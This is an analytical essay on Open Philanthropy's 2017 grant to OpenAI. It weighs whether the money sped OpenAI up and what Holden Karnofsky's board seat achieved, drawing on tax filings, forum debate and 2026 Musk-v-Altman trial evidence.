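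Agrippa doubted that many of the people who planned to move into safety later actually did, and suggested that the movement ask for specific commitments before giving anyone the benefit of the doubt. Four years later, one of the defenders, who had argued that capabilities work was valuable training, told Agrippa, "you were significantly closer to the correct position than I was". The defender added that both of them should have asked whether anyone could draw a clear line between alignment and capabilities research.

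That concession matters for careers at OpenAI, but only indirectly for the grant. Some later critics connect the two, saying that the foundation's support let OpenAI present itself as safer than it was and made it seem a respectable place to work for people worried about AI. Some defenders agree that the staff mattered far more than the money. If so, the grant could have mattered most as an endorsement, for good or ill.

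### Looking for the endorsement effect

The best evidence would be testimony from a researcher who joined OpenAI because Open Philanthropy had backed it, or from a donor whom the grant had reassured, but no such testimony is known. In the thread under Hoffman's post, one commenter said they could not think of anyone, among friends or on the internet, who had taken the partnership as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety.

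A comment on Hoffman's earlier post offered the kind of reassurance he was worried about. The commenter told readers that OpenAI was no longer the organisation its founders had conceived and was now open in name only, and credited this largely to the safety-minded people who had gone to work there and to "now Holden on the board". Karnofsky had been a director for only a few weeks. This was a single remark, however, and the commenter already knew the subject well.

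Whether such reassurance misled anyone depends on what Karnofsky did with the board seat. If he made OpenAI more careful, people were right to trust it more because he was there. The endorsement did harm only if it led people to trust OpenAI more than his influence justified.

Another possible test is the timing of recruitment, which mostly counts against a large effect. Christiano and Dario Amodei were already at OpenAI when Hoffman wrote. Both had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 paper that set out practical research questions. The grant did not attract either of them. DeepMind belonged to Google and never had a grant of this kind, but people worried about AI went to work there too and built up a safety team. So they did not need Open Philanthropy's approval to join a leading laboratory. More of them may have chosen OpenAI because of it, but nobody seems to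 have counted how many did.

80,000 Hours makes it harder to count the people who joined OpenAI because of the grant. Its advice and job listings probably reached more potential recruits than a grant write-up did, and Good Ventures funded both organizations. Someone who took a job at OpenAI after reading 80,000 Hours might have followed advice that the grant had influenced, or advice that would have been the same without it.

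Investors are the least likely to have cared about a foundation's opinion of OpenAI's safety. The backers of its capped-profit company could earn a return, and they could judge the laboratory by its research. They would have learned little about the return or the research from the foundation's opinion.

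## Whether the money sped OpenAI up

In a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the board seat, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, said he thought the critics were assuming that the foundation had helped bring OpenAI into existence. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". That is hard to dispute, since OpenAI had already been running for fifteen months when the foundation made the grant.

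After looking through messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, Moskovitz concluded that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run low on money sooner. It would then have raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019. He thought the original backers might also have given more. A commenter asked whether this meant that the grant had basically no effect on acceleration, and Moskovitz said yes. He even hoped that "we actually slowed acceleration by participating".

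The same commenter thought few critics believed that OpenAI owed its existence to the grant. In the commenter's view, critics worried that the grant might have sped OpenAI up, because without it OpenAI would have had less money or had to accept worse terms from someone else.

Another commenter asked whether OpenAI would have lasted long enough to impress anyone. In July 2019, when OpenAI already had results to show, Microsoft agreed to invest about $1 billion in the for-profit company. The commenter argued that frontier research is unpredictable and that money can partly make up for bad luck. If an expensive experiment yields nothing, a laboratory can drop the idea or change a few settings and try again, and the choice may depend on how much money is left.

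The commenter compared this to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a ball, where perhaps one ball in a hundred is a breakthrough. With these invented figures, a laboratory that has only $30 million has a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99³⁰). If a laboratory already has $100 million, another $30 million raises its chance from 63% to 73%. If it already has $1 billion, the extra money makes almost no difference. The commenter accepted that the grant mattered little if OpenAI had plenty of other funding.

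Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He argued that when its money ran out, OpenAI would have needed to raise another $30 million, at whatever valuation, to reach its next good result, rather than $1 billion at once. He had been on the board of Vicarious, an AI company that did only research for most of its life. Its investors put in money when somebody got excited about the story and the company passed smaller milestones. He added that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the $1 billion its backers had promised.

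Most of the $1 billion never arrived, though Moskovitz knew far more about how investors behave than his critics did. Musk gave $38 million. He conceded at the 2026 trial that he had spoken of committing up to $1 billion, as *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026) reported. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) found that YC Research, one of the announced backers, never gave any money, and found no record of any from Thiel. Apart from the grant, OpenAI received about $100 million in donations from 2016 to 2019, so in the urn story it is the laboratory whose chances go from 63% to 73%.

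### OpenAI's finances after Musk stopped paying

The three-week trial in Oakland, California, arose from a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine jurors, whose role was advisory, took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted their verdict and dismissed the claims on 18 May. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Fortune (2026) reported.

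The verdict was about a deadline, so it left the dispute over money unresolved, and both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. OpenAI argued in its defence that only a for-profit company could raise enough, so it suited Altman to describe the nonprofit as poor. Musk's lawyer suggested that donors could have paid for everything, and pointed out that Stanford had raised $3 billion.

Altman testified that Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped when he did not get control of the planned for-profit, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI published an email that supports this, in which Musk told the other founders on 20 September 2017 that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until they made a firm commitment to stay. He had been giving $20 million a year in cash, twice as much as Open Philanthropy.

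Altman said that after Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, "we were kind of running the org on a shoestring", with very little cash in reserve. OpenAI set out to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's trial coverage (*Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*). The major donors included Good Ventures, the video game executive Gabe Newell, the investor Reid Hoffman's foundation, and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research.

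Musk gave the court a different impression, saying he had donated more than $10 million after the founders assured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle* also reported his testimony that he paid $3 million a year in rent for OpenAI's main office, possibly through 2020. If much of the later money was rent, the two men's accounts are consistent.

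The tax filings support Altman's account. At the end of 2017 OpenAI had $6.8 million in cash and savings, enough for less than three months of spending at that year's rate. It also owed $3 million to one or more of its officers or directors, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*.

OpenAI's 2018 fundraising total included $20 million that a donor had pledged in 2017, according to *Schedule O* of its 2018 tax return. OpenAI therefore raised only about $30 million in new donations during 2018, against its goal of $100 million.

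The note does not name the donor, but $20 million is exactly what Open Philanthropy had left to pay on its grant after the first instalment. TechCrunch dates the three payments to 2017, 2018 and 2019, which seems to rule out Open Philanthropy as the donor. However, OpenAI received only $33.6 million in donations in 2019, and by TechCrunch's account $30 million of that came from a single donor-advised fund, a kind of account that lets people give anonymously. The remaining $3.6 million is too little to include a $10 million payment. The explanation may be that Good Ventures kept its books from July to June, as Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* shows it did in a later year. A payment in the second half of 2018 would then fall in the foundation's financial year ending in 2019.

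If this reading is right, the grant would have mattered a good deal more than one would expect from its 23% share of OpenAI's donations from 2016 to 2019. The foundation would have provided 40% of donations in 2018, and the $20 million was as much as Musk used to give in a year. The full $30 million would equal 37% of OpenAI's spending in 2017 and 2018.

### How much time $30 million bought

The grant could pay for 12 × 30 ÷ S months of OpenAI's work, where S is OpenAI's annual spending in millions of dollars. The table takes total spending and donations from ProPublica and computing costs from TechCrunch.

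| Year | Total spending | Spending on cloud computing | Donations | Months of work that $30 million would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.2 million | $2.3 million | $13.8 million | 32 |
| 2017 | $28.7 million | $7.9 million | $33.2 million | 12.6 |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | $30.6 million | $49.9 million | 7 |

The table leaves out 2019 because that year's filing covers only the nonprofit, while the new company was paying for most of the research. Including the nonprofit's $3.3 million of spending would make the grant look like enough to fund OpenAI for nine years.

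The 32-month estimate is far too high because nobody expected OpenAI to stay as small as it was in 2016. If $10 million arrived in 2017 and $20 million in 2018, the grant covered 4.2 months of spending at the 2017 rate and 4.7 months at the 2018 rate, or about nine months in all.

Without the grant, and with its other income and spending unchanged, OpenAI would have run out of cash before the end of 2017 and been nearly $11 million short by the end of 2018. To avoid this, it would have had to find more donors, bring in investors or spend less.

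According to the filings, OpenAI's total spending rose by $22.9 million between 2017 and 2018, and its spending on cloud computing rose by $22.7 million, so cloud computing accounted for almost all of the increase. Nobody can trace a general support grant to particular expenses, but if this one let OpenAI spend more in 2018 than it otherwise would have, the extra money probably went to computing rather than to more safety researchers.

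OpenAI's leaders thought they most needed computing power. In June 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI was then training a program to play the video game Dota 2 one-on-one. Sutskever expected the full game, which has five players on each side, to need experiments at least ten times larger.

A month later he proposed expanding from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train most AI systems, to 5,000. He estimated that the hardware would cost no more than $12 million and that running it for a year would cost $5–6 million. One $10 million instalment of the grant would have covered more than half of the total.

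OpenAI rented computing and does not seem to have bought the hardware, since all its equipment had cost only $1.9 million by the end of 2018. In February 2018 it agreed to spend at least $63 million with Google over two years, TechCrunch reported, although it had started the year with less than $7 million in the bank. The contract may have been easier to sign because OpenAI knew a donor had promised it another $20 million.

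Money was not OpenAI's only constraint. In the email about GPUs, Sutskever also wrote that OpenAI was held back by the number of "smart people trying out ideas". Extra computing power is less useful to a laboratory with too few people to use it.

### If other donors had filled the gap

When Open Philanthropy recommended the grant in March 2017, it could reasonably have expected other donors to provide the money if it did not. Musk was still funding OpenAI and had once offered to cover whatever the others did not give. If he had given another $10 million a year, OpenAI would have developed at the same speed, and the grant's only real effect would have been to put Karnofsky on the board.

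Some donors did step in when OpenAI was short of money. After Musk withheld his money in late 2017, Reid Hoffman "bridged the gap to cover salaries and operations", according to OpenAI. OpenAI also told TechCrunch that all six people who joined the board after Musk left became donors.

But OpenAI was already asking for as much as it could get. It wanted $100 million in 2018 and fell about $50 million short, even with the foundation's money. Wealthy supporters might have given more to save OpenAI from closing than they gave to help it grow, but it is hard to believe they would have replaced all of the foundation's $30 million. Moskovitz's second scenario looks much less plausible after September 2017 than it did in March.

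### If the for-profit had come sooner

Moskovitz's main scenario fits the emails better. Brockman wrote in July 2017 that OpenAI should become a for-profit doing research and hardware from 2018. Quotations in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) show that Musk was also talking that year about turning the nonprofit into some kind of company. In January 2018 Brockman reported that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite for investments". TechCrunch found that Reid Hoffman's foundation put $50 million into the for-profit in 2018. Hoffman was already a donor, and this investment was larger than the whole grant.

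In this scenario the grant could even have slowed OpenAI down. OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in March 2019. If the grant delayed that step by nine months, OpenAI would otherwise have had to turn to investors by about mid-2018. Investors could offer far more than donors, so OpenAI might have paid for large experiments sooner. This may be part of what Moskovitz meant when he said he hoped the foundation had slowed acceleration, though he could equally have been thinking of Karnofsky's influence on the board.

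Having less cash might not have led OpenAI to set up a for-profit sooner. Its leaders had wanted one since the summer of 2017, but the quarrel with Musk and the difficulty of finding a structure that everyone could accept delayed them. Less cash would not have solved either problem, though it might have pushed them to decide, since they were still unsure about the change. Altman told Musk in September 2017 that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and the following January Brockman listed trying to remain a nonprofit among the ways to keep "the moral high ground".

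OpenAI might also have raised less in 2018 than in 2019. By the middle of 2018 it had beaten the best players at one-against-one Dota, which Moskovitz could fairly call a milestone. It had much less to show by then in the five-player game, where its program beat a team of very strong players later that year. Even with those results, the for-profit's early investors provided far less than OpenAI wanted, according to Altman's testimony. So investors did have the interest Brockman had described, but it was limited until Microsoft invested.

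A shortage of money in late 2017 could also have pushed OpenAI towards Musk. He wanted to own a majority of the for-profit and be its chief executive, and the other founders nearly accepted. After they refused, he proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, which by OpenAI's account would have given it a billion-dollar budget immediately. OpenAI's team did not want to work at Tesla.

Open Philanthropy's money may have made it easier for OpenAI to turn Musk down. No direct evidence shows that the grant influenced the decision, and nobody in the forum discussion raised the possibility. But if a poorer OpenAI had given in, it would have had much more money to spend on AI, and Musk, who thought it was hopelessly behind Google, would have controlled it.

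The worst of OpenAI's shortage of money seems to have been over by December 2018, when Altman told Musk that it should have enough for about the next two years, "even with aggressive growth". This is surprising at first, because at the end of that month the nonprofit had only $19.2 million in cash and savings, enough for four and a half months at the year's average rate of spending.

Altman must have been counting other money. Reid Hoffman's $50 million investment and the $30 million anonymous donation that arrived in 2019 would bring the total to about $99 million, enough for 23 months at the 2018 rate. That allows for no growth, so he may also have expected something from Microsoft, with which he was negotiating a computing deal. He also had a reason to sound confident, since Musk had spent the year predicting that OpenAI would fail.

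The email is consistent with what Altman said in court about a very short runway, because in court he was describing the period after Musk stopped paying. Together, his two statements suggest that the grant mattered most from the autumn of 2017 to late 2018, when OpenAI no longer had Musk's money and did not yet have investors.

### If OpenAI had grown more slowly

The critics' case is strongest if neither donors nor investors would have replaced the money in time. OpenAI would then have had to scale back its plans for 2018, and computing was the obvious thing to cut.

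In that case the grant sped OpenAI up by at most about nine months, the amount of work it paid for. The real figure would be lower, because a laboratory that has to save money drops its least promising experiments first. The effect also depends on what OpenAI would have dropped. In 2017 the Dota project used a lot of computing power, and without it OpenAI would have lost publicity and perhaps investors. Cutting the work on language, where Altman reported "fast progress" in December 2018, would have affected the later chatbots more directly.

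The commenter also suggested that, without the grant, OpenAI might have run out of money before it could impress Microsoft. The grant would then have made an enormous difference, since there might have been no ChatGPT without it. The accounts show that this was a reasonable worry at the end of 2017. But Reid Hoffman was willing to cover salaries in an emergency and to invest $50 million soon afterwards, Brockman had a list of people interested in investing, and Musk was offering to take OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI could well have ended up smaller or under someone else's control, but it was unlikely to close.

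Without the grant, some mixture of these outcomes seems more likely than any one of them. Reid Hoffman and a few others might have given a bit more, the for-profit might have arrived a few months earlier on worse terms, and OpenAI might have rented less computing in 2018. If so, the grant probably sped OpenAI up by a few months at most. Moskovitz could still be right that it had no effect, or even slowed OpenAI down, but the accounts do not justify as much confidence as he expressed.

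Speeding OpenAI up by a few months would also probably have sped up AI as a whole by less. When OpenAI had 600 GPUs, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 and Facebook's AI laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. He was guessing about competitors, but by his estimate OpenAI would have had only a twentieth as many GPUs as Google Brain even with 5,000. If OpenAI had shrunk, many of its researchers would probably have continued their work elsewhere. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI lost people almost entirely over pay, so richer laboratories were already hiring them away.

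The grant could therefore have sped up the whole field mainly through what OpenAI did later. If ChatGPT set off a race among the large laboratories, and the grant brought its release forward by three months, the race began up to three months early. The grant would have made less difference if a competitor had been about to release something similar. This does not include any recruits or goodwill that OpenAI gained from the foundation's endorsement, which money from another donor might not have brought.

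## What the board seat achieved from 2017 to 2021

During Karnofsky's roughly four years as a director, OpenAI changed from a nonprofit that gave away much of its research into a business that sold access to its AI and relied on Microsoft for money. Open Philanthropy had wanted a say in such decisions. Court documents show part of Karnofsky's view on one of them, the 2017 plan for a for-profit company. For the others, the public has little more than the outcomes and statements from people connected to the foundation.

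### The for-profit plan of 2017

On 22 September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI, emailed him about a conversation she had just had with Altman. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages released in the lawsuit or published by OpenAI. Zilis wrote that Brockman and Sutskever thought donors would give hundreds of millions of dollars if OpenAI made a real effort, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Altman had also mentioned that "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit". Karnofsky had "potentially offered" a more substantial amount if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but had not firmly committed. Altman "threw out a $100M figure" for the possible amount.

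This is third-hand evidence, since Zilis was telling Musk what Altman had told her about Karnofsky. She wrote on the same day and had little reason to make it up. Altman had some reason to exaggerate, because Musk had cut off his funding two days earlier and it would have helped Altman if Musk thought another donor might step in. The $100 million seems to be Altman's number, and he may have suggested it to Karnofsky or guessed. It was more than three times the original grant and two and a half times what the foundation recommended for all its work on AI risk that year.

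Still, the email is decent evidence that Karnofsky objected and used the prospect of more money to support his objection, but poor evidence that he changed the outcome. Musk had already broken off the talks on 20 September, after Brockman and Sutskever wrote that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" of AGI. In the same letter, they called Altman a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk and did not mention Karnofsky. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) credited Altman, Brockman and Sutskever with refusing Musk's demands.

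Karnofsky may have had no part in the negotiations. The published emails about them do not list him as a recipient, although some recipients' names are blacked out. Musk's proposal for the new company's board did not reserve a seat for him. Musk and the three other founders would have seats, and the rest would go to new lead investors or allies and to independent members. All but one of the existing directors would have to approve each newcomer. If the founders had accepted, Karnofsky might have kept his seat on the board of a nonprofit that no longer did the important work.

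In its commentary on Brockman's private notes, OpenAI maintains that he and Sutskever preferred a for-profit company but were open to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit if it could raise enough. Karnofsky's offer might have helped it do so, but he would have had to find a good deal more than Altman's figure. In August, Brockman and Sutskever had told Zilis that the data centre they needed would alone cost $100 million, and she thought they would be satisfied with an initial sum of between $200 million and $1 billion. After the talks with Musk collapsed, Brockman still wrote in his notes that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

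The extra money does not seem to have come, since donations to OpenAI in 2018 fell far short of its goal. Perhaps the offer was never firm, or it lapsed once OpenAI's leaders returned to the idea of taking investors, which they had done by the spring.

### Musk's exit and the balance of the board

Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, reported Brockman's testimony that he, Altman and Sutskever had discussed removing Musk from the board before Musk resigned voluntarily in February 2018. Brockman and Sutskever decided against it because it felt wrong personally, though right for the mission. Removing a director would normally take a board vote, so the founders might have needed Karnofsky's support, but it is not known whether they asked him.

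Three weeks before Musk left the board, he told the founders that "the current board situation is very weak" and that OpenAI needed highly credible people to join it. The board then included Karnofsky, who had been a director for ten months.

But Musk's exit made Karnofsky's vote count for more. In late March, Zilis told Musk that Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, was "the potential fifth" to replace him. If she was counting correctly, the board had only four active members until D'Angelo joined, so Karnofsky needed one ally to deadlock a vote. The foundation probably also provided about 40% of OpenAI's donations that year.

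Karnofsky was never in such a strong position again. By March 2019 the board had eight directors, and that July Microsoft agreed to invest more than thirty times the whole grant. If he had a large effect on OpenAI, it was most likely in 2018, when OpenAI wrote its Charter and designed the capped-profit company.

### The Charter

The Charter is a statement of principles that OpenAI published on 9 April 2018. Altman had sent Musk a draft a week earlier, and Musk replied that it sounded fine. In the draft, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable creative work. Several of its commitments bear on what the foundation wanted from the partnership:

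- If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.
- OpenAI would publish most of its research for the time being, but expected to publish less in future because of concerns about safety and security.
- OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities, because advocating for safety would not give it enough influence by itself.

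The first two commitments may reflect Karnofsky's influence, since he had worried in public about racing and about publishing dangerous results, but OpenAI's founders had held similar views without his help. In January 2016, more than a year before Karnofsky joined the board, Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In the same email he argued that it does not matter who wins if everyone dies, and therefore called for more work on safety.

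The promise to assist a rival goes further than anything in the founders' published emails. An outside director could well have pushed for it, but so could OpenAI's safety researchers, who had thought about races as much as Karnofsky had. The promise was also easy to avoid keeping, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough to success and committed enough to safety, and would work out the details case by case. A director could remind his colleagues of the promise but could not make them act on it.

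If Karnofsky helped with the Charter, he also accepted its commitment to stay at the cutting edge, which is what critics such as Benjamin Hoffman feared. He may not have seen this as a concession, since he had wanted a seat at a leading laboratory.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI announced OpenAI LP on 11 March 2019. According to the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk a few days earlier, the company was a limited partnership, a business with one partner in charge and others who mainly share in the profits. The OpenAI nonprofit was the partner in charge, and the investors and employees were the limited partners.

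Each limited partner agreed in advance to a maximum return. For first-round investors, this was 100 times what they put in. Any return above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Everyone who invested or worked there had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and two rules were supposed to keep the directors from putting profit first. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only those without one could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, such as payments to investors and employees. Altman later told Musk that the board could even cancel all the equity if safety required it.

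The draft named eight directors. Three of them, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, worked for OpenAI. The five outside directors were D'Angelo, Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Sue Yoon and Tasha McCauley. Hoffman had helped to lead the company's first investment round.

The voting rule could have made Karnofsky's vote much stronger. At most three of the eight directors could hold stakes, and if three did, only five would vote on a conflict between profit and the mission. If Karnofsky counted as having no stake, he would then need only two allies for a majority instead of the usual four. How much this helped would depend on who decided whether a question involved a conflict.

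Karnofsky was on the board when it agreed to all this. Lopatto and Field reported that lawyers at the 2026 trial went through documents showing that the board had approved the 2018 agreement that set up the partnership, but they did not report how individual directors voted. About a year after Karnofsky was "irked" by a for-profit plan, his board approved a different one. He may have voted against it and lost, come to believe that OpenAI could not raise enough as a nonprofit, or helped to negotiate the safeguards and supported the plan because of them.

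If the third explanation is right, the seat was a real success, and the safeguards do look like what a director in Karnofsky's position would ask for. But Zilis credited Altman with the central idea in her emails. In March 2018 she wrote that he was "thinking through" an arrangement in which four or five large companies could invest, with returns capped at 50 times their money. By the time of the announcement, the cap for the first investors was 100 times, so if Karnofsky was pressing for a strict limit, he did not get the one Altman had first described.

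Altman had his own reasons for wanting safeguards. He was turning a charity into something investors could buy into, and he needed its staff and donors to accept the change. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he sent Musk terms in August 2018 under which the directors owed duties only to the nonprofit, with a warning that investors should treat their money as being "in the spirit of a donation". Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, was unimpressed and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure".

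The rules on voting and stakes were unusual and could have mattered a great deal. They gave a director the legal right to put safety ahead of profit, but they didn't ensure that his colleagues would agree with him about when to do so.

### Microsoft, GPT-2 and GPT-3

Altman was already discussing a multibillion-dollar investment when he sent Musk the draft announcement, and Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in July 2019. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* quotes one of Musk's lawyers as saying Microsoft had invested $13 billion by 2023. The 2019 contract, which became public at the trial, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", almost the Charter's wording. So at least some of the Charter became part of a binding agreement with OpenAI's largest investor. It is unknown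 whether Karnofsky had anything to do with either document.

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 in stages best matches what Karnofsky had hoped for. OpenAI announced the program, which wrote unusually fluent text, in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce misleading text in bulk. It then released larger versions, ending with the full one that November. A year before the announcement, Karnofsky had told 80,000 Hours that a frontier laboratory would some day have to decide which results were too dangerous to share.

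The match is suggestive, but the decision also followed from the Charter and from views that Sutskever had held since 2016. OpenAI's founders had considered giving the board the final decision on such releases. In October 2015 Altman suggested a "Safety Board" that would act as a "second key" for anything dangerous, and the next month he planned to write a similar rule into the bylaws. Karnofsky would have had a vote if OpenAI adopted the rule and applied it to GPT-2, but neither is established.

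It is hard to say which outcome with GPT-3 would have counted as a success for a safety-minded director. OpenAI started selling access to this much stronger model in June 2020, although its draft announcement of March 2019 had described it as focused "exclusively" on developing new technology rather than commercial products. Customers used GPT-3 over the internet without getting a copy, so OpenAI could watch for misuse and cut off access. A director worried about misuse might prefer this to publishing the model, while one worried about races between AI developers might object that it gave OpenAI customers it had to keep and a reason to release the next model sooner.

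That September, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially "captured" OpenAI. Altman defended the deal to him in private, writing that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars and that Microsoft was the way to get them "with the least compromise". He added that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of the model for its own products but could still release its work itself. It is not clear from these exchanges what Karnofsky thought of the licence or whether the board debated it.

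### What the foundation's side has said

In the 2023 forum discussion of the seat, Moskovitz gave the fullest account of what Karnofsky did on the board. He wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time and energy on them. Moskovitz was not sure how much anyone could legally share, and warned that a director's effect is "pretty tough" to establish.

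Moskovitz had talked to Karnofsky about it, so he was well placed to know what Karnofsky tried to do, but he had also paid for the grant and was not a neutral judge of it. He makes the modest claim that Karnofsky raised certain subjects and asked people to think about them. This fits the limited powers of one director and Karnofsky's 2018 description of the seat. Moskovitz does not describe any decision that changed as a result.

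A commenter in the same discussion made a stronger claim. They remembered Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, mentioning that the seat had led to positive changes and that in retrospect she did not think it was a bad decision. She could not describe the changes because of a confidentiality agreement. This is hearsay, since the commenter was recalling a remark by Cotra, who was not on the board and had presumably heard about the changes from Karnofsky or another colleague.

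The confidentiality is believable, since directors do have to keep an organisation's secrets, but it means outsiders cannot check the claim. Cotra might have meant a major safeguard, or a few extra hires on a safety team. Another commenter said a reasonable critic would ask for some "clear wins" that the foundation could share, but nobody in the discussion offered one.

Altman's early plans are some indirect evidence that OpenAI's leaders would listen to Karnofsky. In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman proposed to Musk a five-person governing group that would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. The five were Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Moskovitz. Altman had therefore wanted Moskovitz involved well before the foundation offered any money, and he may have taken Karnofsky's opinions more seriously as a result.

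### Why a director's influence is hard to prove

Directors mostly talk until they agree, and one vote seldom settles a matter. Musk, who had sat on several boards, told Sutskever in 2017 that when the directors are good, smart people, one person's vote hardly ever decides a serious fight. Karnofsky could therefore have influenced OpenAI in ways the board's votes would not show. He might have privately persuaded Altman of something that the board later approved unanimously, or Altman might have dropped an idea before it reached the board because he expected Karnofsky to object.

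OpenAI's plan for an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, shows how hard it can be to assign credit. In January 2018 Altman reported that members of the safety team had a lot of concerns about it. Ten days later Musk refused to support it, and Brockman replied that the founders' own thinking had moved the same way. By March they had dropped the plan. Any of these three reasons could explain the decision, so if Karnofsky also opposed the plan, his opposition may have changed nothing. Likewise, even if someone found a memo in which Karnofsky proposed half of the Charter, OpenAI might have adopted those parts without him.

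The published record is also a poor source of information about Karnofsky. The Verge lists about eighty exhibits that the court had released by 1 May 2026, and its descriptions name him once, for the Zilis email. Otherwise the published emails name him only in the 2019 list of directors. The trial continued for more than two weeks after that date, so later exhibits may mention him too. But the lawyers chose the documents for a dispute about Musk's donations and what OpenAI had promised in return, so they had no particular reason to look for Karnofsky's arguments about safety.

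For the same reason, Musk's dealings with OpenAI are unusually well documented. After Musk left the board, Altman still sent him the Charter, the terms of the new company and its announcement, and asked to talk to him about Microsoft. Altman therefore consulted people who had no vote, and he may have consulted Karnofsky just as often in unpublished messages. So the near absence of Karnofsky's name from the published record is only weak evidence that he had little influence. It does count against the idea that he was central to the for-profit talks, because the court released so much material about them.

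Board minutes would show which decisions came before the directors, who attended, how they voted when they disagreed and whether Karnofsky asked for an objection to be recorded. They might settle what he did about OpenAI LP and the Microsoft deal. They would be less useful for showing whether he persuaded anyone, because minutes usually leave out most of the argument. For that, a historian would want Karnofsky's emails to Altman and successive drafts of the Charter and the partnership agreement with the directors' comments. If a draft lacked a safeguard, Karnofsky asked for it and a later draft included it, that would be far better evidence of his influence than anything now public.

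Sworn testimony can include details that minutes omit. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which mostly concerns the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023, Sutskever describes a call about a possible merger with the rival laboratory Anthropic, including which director seemed keenest on the idea and how he felt about it himself. He also says that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A director can evidently hold a strong view for a long time without bringing it to a vote. However, Sutskever could not remember who had left the board before the balance shifted.

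Sutskever and McCauley served on the board with Karnofsky and could describe what he did there. Fortune (2026) reported that McCauley and another former director, Helen Toner, testified at the 2026 trial about the decision to fire Altman. The lawyers had little reason to ask McCauley what Karnofsky had achieved, because neither Musk's case nor OpenAI's defence depended on it.

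## Personal ties, Karnofsky's departure and the board after him

When Open Philanthropy recommended the grant, the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were also advising the foundation on technical questions. Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei and was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. About four years later the Amodeis left OpenAI and helped found a rival laboratory, Anthropic, and Karnofsky gave up his board seat. These ties raise doubts about how the foundation chose OpenAI and explain why Karnofsky left the board.

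### What the foundation disclosed

According to later discussions on the Effective Altruism Forum, Open Philanthropy's own write-up of the grant disclosed the engagement, the shared house and Dario Amodei's work as an adviser. Daniela Amodei does not seem to have worked at OpenAI at the time. A forum commenter who looked up her LinkedIn profile found that she joined as a vice president in 2018, and wrote that her brother became one in 2019. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have publicly disclosed either appointment.

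In August 2017 the foundation stopped publishing such disclosures by default, partly to protect the privacy of its staff and grantees. It also removed most old ones from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand the case for a grant. The OpenAI disclosure stayed up. If the foundation had recommended the grant half a year later, it might never have made the ties public.

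Under a later Open Philanthropy conflict-of-interest policy, staff must report conflicts such as having a spouse who is an executive at an organisation the foundation funds. Karnofsky was in roughly that position from 2018, while the foundation was still paying the grant. The policy also requires extra disclosure and review from staff who investigate grants.

### A conflict of interest or useful knowledge

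The objection to these ties is that Karnofsky, who had the closest ties to OpenAI's staff of anyone at the foundation, probably approved its biggest grant and then represented the foundation at OpenAI. Under the foundation's usual procedure, he and Tuna both had to approve the grant, and nobody has shown that he stepped aside.

There is no sign that the Amodeis gained any money from the grant. Their later promotions are weak evidence that they benefited, since OpenAI was growing quickly and Dario Amodei was already well known for his work on safety. The ties more likely affected Karnofsky's judgement. Someone who hears about a laboratory from a future brother-in-law who chose to work there will probably come to think well of it, and this can happen even if everyone is honest.

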